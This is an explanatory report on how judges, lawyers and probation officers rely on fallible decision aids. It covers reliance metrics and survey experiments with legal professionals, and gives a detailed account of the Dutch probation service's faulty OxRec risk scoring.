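# How judges, lawyers and other legal professionals rely on AI decision aids that make mistakes

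## What legal decision aids do, and how reliance on them is measured

A legal decision aid is software that gives a score, match, answer, draft or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges use these aids when setting bail or sentencing, parole boards when considering release, police and prosecutors when trying to identify faces on camera, and lawyers when looking for case law or drafting briefs. All of these aids are sometimes wrong. Some of their mistakes are easy to see, but many are embedded errors, which are mistakes inside a recommendation that shows no sign of them. A risk score of 7 out of 10 looks the same whether or not the software calculated it correctly. An error of this kind affected risk scores in the Dutch probation service.

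The damage done by an error in a decision aid's output depends largely on whether the person who receives it catches it, ignores it or acts on it. Researchers have studied how people respond to such errors for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, but much less in courts and law firms. Most of the terms and measures that legal researchers now use come from the older research outside law.

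### The four kinds of aid

The most studied kind of legal decision aid is the risk assessment instrument, a formula or model that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. Two well-known American examples are COMPAS, which Equivant sells, and the Public Safety Assessment, which computes its scores from nine factors. Courts and parole boards use such instruments in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found that most of the instruments now in use are conventional statistical formulas, though people often call them AI. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could identify was an aid at the Pennsylvania parole board.

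The formula behind a risk score uses recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge usually has the same facts and can also notice remorse or a gang tattoo. But as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, fatigue or a defendant's demeanour may also sway the judge, though they predict little. The judge must also weigh matters that no risk score covers, such as deterrence and retribution. A decision that departs from the aid's recommendation is called an override.

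Sentence-recommendation software proposes the decision itself. For example, a program might compare the facts of a drug conviction with past cases and suggest a term of ten months. The judge sees the suggestion and then imposes a sentence, which may differ from it.

The person who sees an evidence tool's output is often not the person who decides the case. In face matching, for example, an investigator submits a still from a security camera, gets back a list of similar faces from a photo database, and decides whether to treat anyone on the list as a suspect. A judge or jury may hear about the match much later, through a report or a witness, or not at all.

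The newest kind of legal decision aid is the generative assistant, a program built on a large language model that answers legal questions and drafts text. The lawyer sees the draft, decides what to keep and signs the filing, while the court and the other side see only the finished document. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year and organization-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026. In another survey, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

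### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Researchers distinguish between stated trust and reliance. Stated trust is how much confidence people say they have in an aid. Reliance, sometimes called behavioural trust, is how far their decisions follow its advice. A lawyer who calls chatbots untrustworthy but pastes a chatbot's citations into a brief has low stated trust and high reliance. Professional rules mostly concern reliance. Williams reviewed the AI rules and guidance of the New York courts and bar associations and found that the documents that impose duties require lawyers to verify output and do not mention trust, since law regulates conduct rather than attitudes.

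Perceived reliability is the user's own estimate of how often the aid is right, which can differ from its actual reliability. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with actual reliability. Calibration has to be specific to the task. In an example from Williams, a lawyer has often used a tool to summarize short documents and now asks it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. Her good experience with the first task is weak evidence of how well the tool will do the second, and she may not notice that the tasks differ.

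Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right and better than one's own judgment. For example, a judge who never looks at a risk score cannot over-rely on it but may under-rely on it in every case.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much stated opinions and behaviour can differ. In the experiment, 128 psychology undergraduates answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Nobody told the students which answers were right. In the fifth conversation the chatbot always argued against the student's first answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. Students switched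 to the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if the chatbot had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 89% if it had been wrong in all four.

When asked on a scale of 1 to 7 how often the adviser had said incorrect things, students gave an average of 3.0 to the chatbot that had always been right and 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong. They saw the second as somewhat less reliable but relied on it just as much. The rates of reliance were high partly because students had little confidence on the question chosen, but that applies equally to all the groups.

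Stated attitudes give some evidence of how people use AI advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. This correlation is moderate and leaves more than 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research. A survey of lawyers' opinions therefore cannot replace a study of their decisions. In law, survey experiments with 1,019 professionals have compared opinions with decisions.

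One common explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing other information. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but a judge who carefully weighs a wrong score against the file and still follows it has over-relied without showing automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), users in settings such as aviation show the bias both when they act on wrong advice and when they overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

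Lawyers sometimes cite a case that a chatbot invented, and sometimes miss a controlling precedent because the chatbot's memo left it out. Williams argues that omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. A search of a legal database will expose an invented case, but nothing in the memo points to a missing one, so the reviewer can find it only by redoing the research.

Bengio and colleagues report that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. The bias may also arise when users miss signs of an error or assume that the system's judgment is better than their own. They cite a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants did annotation work with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The size of the effect seems to vary with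 the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a figure from annotation work does not apply to a courtroom.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

When the advice is a number, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice. This is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two.

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

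Suppose a judge puts the chance that a defendant will miss court at 40%. The aid estimates 70%, and the judge settles on 55%. The judge has moved 15 of the 30 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it in full, and a negative value means they moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

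Weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was accurate. A judge who moves halfway toward a badly mistaken score gets the same 0.5 as one who moves halfway toward an accurate score. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their exact definitions. For both measures, people must answer once alone and again after seeing the advice, and the researcher must know the correct answer.

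Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those in which their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those in which their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. Both measures leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that no one can infer reliance from these cases. A person who answered yes both before and after seeing the advice may have ignored it.

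A study of dermatologists illustrates how these measures apply to professionals. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The researchers made the advice wrong for 5 images. They told participants beforehand that the system was about 80% accurate, but not which recommendations were wrong. The results for the 5,352 decisions were as follows.

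| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 | 1,384 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 | 569 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 | 2,853 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 | 546 |

The first row gives a relative AI reliance of 10.04% (139 of 1,384) and the second a relative self-reliance of 85.6% (487 of 569). These doctors usually resisted bad advice but rarely accepted good advice. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%, although the system was right 79% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying it. This is substantial under-reliance, and it is evidence against the assumption that professionals simply defer to machines. More experienced doctors relied on the advice slightly less. Stated trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far the doctors moved toward the advice.

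The scoring probably exaggerates the result. Participants answered on a sliding scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers near the middle as wrong, so some of the 1,245 "wrong" final answers were expressions of doubt. The result also may not apply to judges reading risk scores, since it comes from dermatologists looking at photographs.

In the same table, the rate of over-reliance depends on how it is defined. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the doctors gave up the right answer 14% of the time (82 of 569). Counting every wrong final answer that followed wrong advice raises the figure to 56% (625 of 1,115), because this includes 543 cases in which the doctor was wrong from the start. Both definitions are common. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the broader definition, ten used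 the relative measures and two used a third scheme. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, such as crowd workers.

### When human review adds accuracy

Courts usually justify putting a person between the software and the decision on the ground that the person will catch the software's mistakes. For a yes/no decision, it is possible to work out exactly when this makes decisions more accurate. Let r be the aid's accuracy, c the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and w the share of its wrong advice that the person accepts. The accuracy A of the person and the aid together is then

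A = r·c + (1 − r)(1 − w)

The first term covers right advice that the person accepted, and the second covers wrong advice that the person rejected. Rejecting wrong advice leads to a right decision because only two answers are possible.

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 95% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the aid is right in 900, and the reviewer accepts its advice in 855 of those. The aid is wrong in the other 100, and the reviewer corrects 40 of them. That makes 895 right decisions, or A = 0.895, slightly below the 0.90 the aid would have achieved alone, because the reviewer rejected right advice in 45 cases and corrected wrong advice in only 40.

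This reviewer is not unusually careless. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That puts w at 0.60 or a little higher. The overall result is not unusual either. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that people working with an AI system had usually been less accurate than the system alone.

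For review to add accuracy, the decisions rescued must outnumber the decisions spoiled:

(1 − r)(1 − w) > r(1 − c)

With an aid that is right 90% of the time, right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so the reviewer must reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right advice. This requires w to fall below 0.55 if c stays at 0.95, or c to rise above roughly 0.956 if w stays at 0.60.

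The requirement gets stricter as the aid gets more accurate. To improve on an aid that is 80% accurate, a reviewer who rejects 5% of its right advice needs to catch more than 20% of its errors. If the aid is 95% accurate, the same reviewer needs to catch more than 95% of its errors, and if it is 99% accurate, the reviewer cannot improve on it even by catching every error. The dermatologists' aid was right 79% of the time, so they needed to reject wrong advice at 3.8 times the rate at which they rejected right advice. On the counts above, they rejected it at only about 1.5 times that rate.

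We therefore learn rather little from the overall rate at which people accept advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an aid that is right 66.7% of the time and whose users follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they follow it exactly when it is right, but 33.3% if all of their overrides fall on right advice. An acceptance rate can still serve as a warning sign. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate higher than the aid's accuracy as one sign of excessive reliance. The reviewer in the example above just meets that test, accepting 915 recommendations out of 1,000 from an aid that is right in 900.

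A rise in accuracy also doesn't prove that people have become better at spotting the aid's errors. Suppose a reviewer cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts 80% of both. With the 90% accurate aid, the reviewer makes 740 right decisions in 1,000. If the reviewer starts accepting 95% of all advice, the number rises to 860, although the reviewer is no better at spotting errors and now accepts 95 of them instead of 80. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes this point in general form. A training course or a new interface may therefore improve accuracy simply by making people accept more advice, and a study has to report c and w separately to rule that out.

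The formula has three limits in legal settings. It counts all mistakes equally, although detaining someone who would have returned to court is a different kind of wrong from releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. It also compares the reviewed decision only with the aid alone, when a comparison with the unaided judge is also sensible. A judge who would be right 80% of the time unaided gains a good deal from an aid that raises the figure to 89.5%, even if the aid alone would have done slightly better. Finally, the formula assumes there are only two possible answers, but a judge who rejects a wrong recommendation of a ten-month sentence may still choose the wrong sentence.

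Counting accepted and rejected advice works even less well for drafted text, since a lawyer rarely accepts or rejects a whole memo. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people writing customer-support answers with a language model. It found that users often kept their own correct answer and added the model's text to it, even where the two conflicted. A simple count can't record that behavior. For legal drafting, Williams proposes measuring how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, separately for each tool and task. As of July 2026, Williams found no body of evidence that supplied those rates.

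## How errors get into a recommendation and stay there

Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends partly on where it came from. A probation officer who suspects that a form contains the wrong criminal record can check the form against the file. To find a mistake in the formula, the officer needs the published formula and the time to work through it. The table lists the main sources of error in legal decision aids and the check that would expose each one.

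| Source of the error | Example | What the user would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable misprediction | A person with a low risk score reoffends | Nothing available at the time; only the later outcome reveals it |
| Wrong input data | The form lists a conviction that belongs to someone else | Each entry, against the case file |
| Faulty implementation of a formula | The software gives drug use the wrong weight | The software's result, against a calculation from the published formula |
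| Model applied to the wrong population | A formula built on prisoners scores people awaiting trial | The study that tested the model, to see whom it covered |
| Outdated law | A memo relies on a statute that has since changed | The current status of each authority |
| Invented or misdescribed sources | A memo cites a case that does not exist, or misstates what the court held | Whether each source exists, and then its text |

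Lawyers can make the last two checks with ordinary legal research. A misdescribed case is harder to catch than an invented one because it turns up in a database search, so a lawyer has to read it to find the error.

### Why a valid instrument is still wrong about many people

Predictive validity is how well an instrument's scores match what people later do. Researchers most often measure it with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every reoffender scored above every non-reoffender.

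Real instruments fall well short of an AUC of 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, which found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. This means the instruments rank the wrong person as higher risk in roughly 27% to 36% of pairs. Another review, of nine instruments used in sentencing, found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. When smaller studies were included, AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82, so in at least one study an instrument did worse than chance.

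The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an instrument doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same even though every estimate would be wrong. Researchers therefore also look at calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% should reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

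Even a perfectly calibrated instrument leads to many wrong predictions about individuals. Suppose it gives 100 people a 40% chance of reoffending, and that figure is correct for each of them. About 40 will reoffend, but a judge can't tell which ones from the score, because all 100 have the same one. A judge who predicts that none will reoffend is wrong about roughly 40 people, and a judge who predicts that all will is wrong about roughly 60.

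A court that uses such scores also has to choose a threshold above which it treats someone as a risk. A false positive is a person above the threshold who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a person below it who does. Consider a hypothetical instrument that sorts 1,000 people into three groups. Of the 500 people it rates as low risk, 20% reoffend, compared with 40% of the 300 it rates as medium risk and 60% of the 200 it rates as high risk. Its AUC is 0.68, near the middle of the range for pretrial instruments.

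| Whom the court treats as a risk | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 340 | 340 |
| The high-risk group | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| The high-risk and medium-risk groups | 260 | 100 | 360 |

Lowering the threshold to include the medium-risk group prevents 120 false negatives and adds 180 false positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the court weighs the two kinds of mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice, and more data about the instrument cannot settle it. The table also shows why simple accuracy is a poor measure. Treating nobody as a risk is correct for 66% of people, only four percentage points fewer than relying on the high-risk label.

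A risk label can mislead even when the score behind it is correct. OxRec, a risk assessment instrument that the Dutch probation service used, labelled a person "high" risk if the chance of any reoffending within two years was above 50%. For violent reoffending, the label began at 30%. The same officers used STATIC-99R, an instrument for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, which labels a person "high" risk from about 20%. The STATIC-99R software showed them the label without the percentage. An officer who assumed that "high" meant the same thing in both instruments would have misread the risk.

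### The OxRec case

The best-documented case of faulty scoring comes from the Netherlands, where three probation organizations advise prosecutors and judges on suspects, convicted people and prisoners. In 2018 they began using OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), which researchers at the University of Oxford had developed two years earlier. The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, employment and drug use, to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. In 2023 and 2024, officers used it more than 43,500 times a year.

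In February 2026, the Dutch justice ministry published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The inspectors compared the program code with the published formulas and concluded that the probation service had never applied OxRec correctly.

The most serious fault was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for people who have been in prison on people who have not, and vice versa. It therefore set the risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. The software also gave drug use too little weight in predicting general reoffending, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571, so it underestimated the risk for people who misused drugs.

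Another fault happened to do no harm. The software wrongly classed anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner, but because of the swap, it scored them with the prisoners' formula, which was correct for them.

Adapting the model to the Netherlands caused other problems. The original OxRec included migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch version dropped migration background because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, which was the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had one. The developers also had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the formula treated everyone as free of it. Officers could not enter a psychosis even when they knew about it, and OxRec underestimated the risk for people who had one.

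According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, this way of dropping variables is normal when researchers test a model on a whole population, but it produces errors when officers score individuals. The sound method would have been to retrain the model without those variables, because removing one changes the proper weight of all the others.

OxRec's weights came from 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch officers also applied them to people who had never been in prison, including suspects who had not been convicted. When the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people before its launch, it substantially overestimated reoffending. They then scaled everyone's predictions down by a constant factor. This corrected the average but kept the Swedish weights, so it could not correct for any difference between the two countries in how strongly drug use or unemployment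 predicted reoffending. The AUC was 0.68 in the Dutch test, down from 0.75 in Sweden.

Eleven of the 13 characteristics also had different definitions in the Swedish data and the Dutch instructions. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. An officer could therefore follow the Dutch instructions exactly and still enter something the formula was not built for.

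### How many scores were wrong

To estimate the effect of the faults, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated each score with the intended formula and again as the probation software did it. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives these results for the risk categories:

| Prediction | Right category | Category too low | Category too high |
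|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The software underestimated the risk of any reoffending in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overestimated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending averaged 1 point or less, because the two swapped formulas give similar results for violent crime.

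Public sources give different figures for the share of misjudged recommendations. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), gives about a quarter, and Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) gives 20%. The report itself supports 21% for any reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. When a member of parliament cited the figure of a quarter in a written exchange with the government, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary replied with 21% and 6%. For the press release, the inspectorate may have counted a recommendation as misjudged if either category was wrong, which would give a figure between 21% and 27%.

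These figures are shares of the input combinations in the simulation, not of real cases. Each combination counted once, however rare it is in practice. Half of the simulated cases therefore involve a severe mental illness, but OxRec's co-developer Seena Fazel says that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have one. The intended formula also included migration background, so the 21% partly reflects a variable that the probation service had deliberately left out. The share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

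The 21% measures only how often the faults changed the category. The other 79% of predictions did not necessarily come true, because even the intended formula, with an AUC of 0.68, would have been wrong about many people.

Fazel disputed the inspectorate's account in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel wrote that the faults arose when the local system implemented the software, without the developers' involvement. Fazel also rejected the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying the developers had adapted it for the Netherlands. In the developers' own simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%.

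The first point fits the inspectors' findings on the swap and the drug weight. It doesn't fully cover the missing variables, because the developers had already left those out when they tested the Dutch version. Both sides are partly right about the Swedish data, since the developers adjusted the overall level of the scores but not the individual weights.

The 1% and the inspectorate's figures may measure different things. On the inspectorate's figures, the average error for any reoffending is about 5 points if we ignore its direction, but only about 2 points if overestimates cancel underestimates. A simulated population that resembles real offenders would also give a different result from a list of every possible combination. A small average error doesn't mean the error is small for a person with psychosis, because the error from omitting the illness falls entirely on the few people who have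 it.

### What officers could override and what courts saw

Officers had to complete OxRec for every suspect or convicted person they assessed. They gathered information on matters such as work, housing and attitude, then entered the 13 characteristics. The software displayed the result, copied the percentages and risk categories into the report, and immediately prompted the officer for a final judgment. Officers could override OxRec if they gave reasons, but they could not remove its score from the report.

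*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found from the probation service's records that the officers' final judgment matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. This agreement doesn't establish that they deferred to OxRec, but the training material encouraged them to. In an internal podcast, a trainer told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as flipping a coin. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate, and some said it could decide a doubtful case.

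Prosecutors and judges received a report that named OxRec and gave its percentage and category. They could see the officer's judgment next to the score, but nothing indicated that the software had used the wrong formula. The inspectors found 97 published Dutch rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate. The courts publish only some of their rulings, so the total is probably higher. All 97 concerned general reoffending, the prediction that the faults affected most.

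### Why nobody noticed

Officers had little chance of finding the swap on their own. Most of the errors were a few percentage points, and a risk of 34% looks no more suspicious than one of 39%. Officers often never learned whether the people they assessed had reoffended. Even when they did, a new crime by someone with a low score would have looked like an ordinary misprediction, which even a sound instrument makes regularly.

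OxRec's weights were public, but the software did not display them, so an officer could not see which characteristics had raised a score, or that drug use counted for less than it should. STATIC-99R, by contrast, shows officers how many points each answer adds, so they can follow the sum. Someone who knew OxRec's published formulas could have found the swap by working out a single case by hand, but no one was responsible for doing so.

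The test on Dutch data before the launch could not have caught these faults, because it examined the model and not the program that officers would use. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the probation service did not test the program well enough to detect them and never repeated the validation. Knowledge of the algorithms was scattered across three organizations, and no person or committee was responsible for maintaining them. The service believed that OxRec was not an AI system under EU law, so it had not started preparing for the checks that the law will require.

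A later validation might not have revealed the swap. If the wrong formula lowers every prisoner's score but keeps the prisoners in the same order, the AUC among prisoners doesn't change. Researchers would have had to check calibration separately for prisoners and non-prisoners. The record of overrides might also have offered a clue, because officers with any sense of the true risks would probably have raised OxRec's category more often for prisoners and lowered it more often for everyone else.

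The probation service received one public warning, but it concerned a different problem. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The service answered that the form did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the estimates by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The inspectors later cited that small effect as a reason against using the score. They reasoned that a variable that is probably a proxy for race or nationality is lawful only if it substantially improves the predictions, and that one with so little effect probably does not. They reached the same conclusion about income, another likely proxy, although nobody had measured how much it improved the predictions. The service had taken no steps to measure or prevent discrimination after the warning, nor had the warning prompted it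 to re-examine the software.

### Suspension and likely harm

The inspectors told the heads of the probation organizations about their first findings in July 2025. The justice ministry told parliament in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that the service corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 times between the warning and the suspension, including some uses after the correction. In the exchange recorded by Struijs and Van Bruggen, the state secretary defended the delay, saying that officers needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of their advice.

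During the suspension, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, but they use structured professional judgment and have a colleague review the result. The ministry wants them to resume using OxRec once the service has verified the software and made the other improvements.

Nobody knows how many decisions the faults changed. The inspectors did not examine how the scores affected the officers' advice or the courts' rulings. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security considers it impossible to find out now, because the advice rested on human judgments that nobody can reconstruct. Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organization, could not rule out that courts had released some people too early or given others longer sentences. But Westerik thought the likelihood "very low", Dutch News reported.

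That may be true of any single case. A wrong score could change the outcome only if it altered the officer's advice and that advice altered the court's decision, and both the officer and the court had other information. But with more than 43,500 uses a year, if the faults changed the outcome in even one case in a thousand, they would have affected more than 40 people a year.

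## What legal professionals say about algorithms and how far they follow them

In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) compared what people in the United States said about algorithms with what they decided. The Dutch inspectors did not make this comparison for probation officers and OxRec. The US researchers ran three survey experiments, on predicting reoffending, issuing a search warrant and choosing a sentence, and asked participants to explain their answers after each one.

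The 1,019 participants all had experience in law enforcement or law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% were paralegals, 29% had worked in law enforcement and 22% had held other legal jobs. Some had held several roles, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only 2.8%, or about 29 people, had been judges. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work.

The researchers did not limit the survey to people who had used algorithms in their jobs. Earlier interviews had suggested that most legal professionals did not recognize tools they often used as algorithms or AI. This is a problem for any survey of attitudes, because people who say they distrust algorithms may not be thinking of the software they already use.

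### Predicting reoffending

Each participant read eight short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. To avoid obvious cases, the researchers chose only defendants who scored between 3 and 8 on the ten-point COMPAS scale. Each profile listed the defendant's age, sex, current charge, number of earlier convictions and juvenile charges. The participant estimated the chance that the defendant would commit another felony within two years, then saw advice and could revise the estimate.

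The researchers attributed the advice to one of three sources, chosen at random: a survey of "286 people like yourself", a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had built from thousands of past records. The advice was the same in all three versions, so any difference in how people treated it came from the description of the source.

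Most participants (79%) stayed closer to their own first estimate than to the advice, giving it a weight below 0.5. Participants gave the judge's advice about 12% more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's about 6% more than the judge's. The researchers found no significant differences between lawyers, paralegals and police. They left judges out of that comparison because there were too few.

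The evidence that participants followed the algorithm more than the judge is weaker than the evidence that they followed it more than the survey. Kennedy and colleagues also measured how far each final estimate was from the advice. Participants' estimates were about six points further from the survey's advice than from the judge's. They were only about one point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, a difference that could be due to chance.

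The researchers calculated the weight of advice from the size of each change and ignored its direction. Someone who started at 40%, saw advice of 70% and dropped to 25% would score 0.5, the same as someone who rose to 55%. This may have inflated the weights a little, but it would distort the comparison between sources only if people moved away from one source more often than from the others.

Legal professionals did not differ much from the public in this respect. In 2022, Kennedy and two other researchers published a similar experiment with a national sample, in which 72% of people gave the advice less than half weight. The public also gave about 6% more weight to the algorithm than to the judge. The main difference was that legal professionals gave the survey less weight than the public did. It is hard to know how they interpreted the survey, since a lawyer could take "people like yourself"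 to mean other lawyers or ordinary citizens.

### What participants wrote about the advice

After the reoffending experiment, participants explained why they did or did not trust the advice. Most of those who had seen the algorithm's advice expressed moderate scepticism. Some objected that they did not know what data it used, and others argued that no formula could predict irrational behaviour. The researchers noted several people whose explanations did not match what they had done.

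| What the participant wrote about the algorithm | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| "I have no idea what it's calculating" | Gave it 4.5% more weight than other sources of advice received |
| Did not think its forecasts were right | Gave it 29% more weight than average |
| "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" | Adopted its forecasts completely, 57% more weight than average |
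| "I mostly trusted the algorithm" | Gave it 10% less weight than average |
| "I trusted all of it" | Gave it 10% less weight than average |
| "Algorithms are good" | Gave it no weight |

The third row also gives a rough estimate of the average weights. Complete adoption is a weight of 1, so if the 57% refers to points on the scale from 0 to 1, the average weight was about 0.43 for the algorithm, 0.37 for the judge and 0.25 for the survey.

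These six people show that words and behaviour can differ in either direction, but not how often they do. Across the whole group, the two matched more closely than in the table. Automated text analysis found that participants wrote slightly more positively about the algorithm than about the judge or the survey, and they also gave the algorithm slightly more weight. They were sceptical of all the advice and discounted it accordingly.

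People can call an algorithm unreliable and then follow it without being inconsistent. Someone who knows only a defendant's age, charge and record may think the algorithm is poor but their own guess is worse. One participant described their first answers as "100% subjective" and assumed that the algorithm was reasonably objective.

That assumption was typical. The few participants who said they trusted the algorithm mostly explained that algorithms are accurate. They had seen no evidence of this algorithm's accuracy, and the researchers had deliberately avoided wording that might hint at its past performance. The participants had inferred that it was accurate from the mention of statistics and thousands of records. Kennedy and colleagues note that in earlier research, online workers who read profiles with the same wording predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. An algorithm therefore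 did not obviously deserve more weight than a survey of people who had read the same facts.

Sceptical participants in Kennedy's experiment also had no evidence to check, so they could only accept the number, reject it or move part of the way towards it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied less on the AI system made more use of the evidence behind its advice, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). One of them said they had to check the system's claims because they didn't trust it. A lawyer who distrusts a chatbot can similarly look up its citations.

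### Issuing a warrant after a face match

In the warrant experiment, participants imagined they were a judge. Investigators wanted a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home, based on an identification made with "75% (probable)" certainty. Depending on the version, the identification came from an anonymous informant who had seen security footage on television, an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots, or a face recognition program that had analysed the footage.

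Across all versions, about 48% of participants said they were likely to issue the warrant and 42% said they were unlikely to. Support was almost identical for the eyewitness and the program, and about 5% higher for each than for the informant. Kennedy and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that participants relied on the program more than on eyewitnesses.

Some participants were confident in the technology, and one wrote that "facial recognition don't lie". Others had doubts but said they would probably issue the warrant anyway, including one who wrote that the data could be "biased on race". The researchers take this as a sign that people rely on the software despite their misgivings. Another explanation is that an American search warrant requires only probable cause, which is well short of certainty, so a judge can doubt a match and still reasonably think that it justifies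 a search.

The experiment also set confidence at 75% for every source. In a real case, a judge would have to ask what a program's confidence figure means and how often such matches are wrong, which depends on the software and image quality.

### Choosing a sentence

The sentencing experiment tested a kind of aid that American courts did not yet use. A defendant with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine and accepted responsibility. The state's guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but the judge could go lower or higher. Participants then read an assessment that the defendant was a low risk and a recommendation of two years. These came from either the prosecutors, an experienced judge, a probation officer, or an algorithm that judges and computer scientists had developed. Participants chose a sentence between 1 and 20 years.

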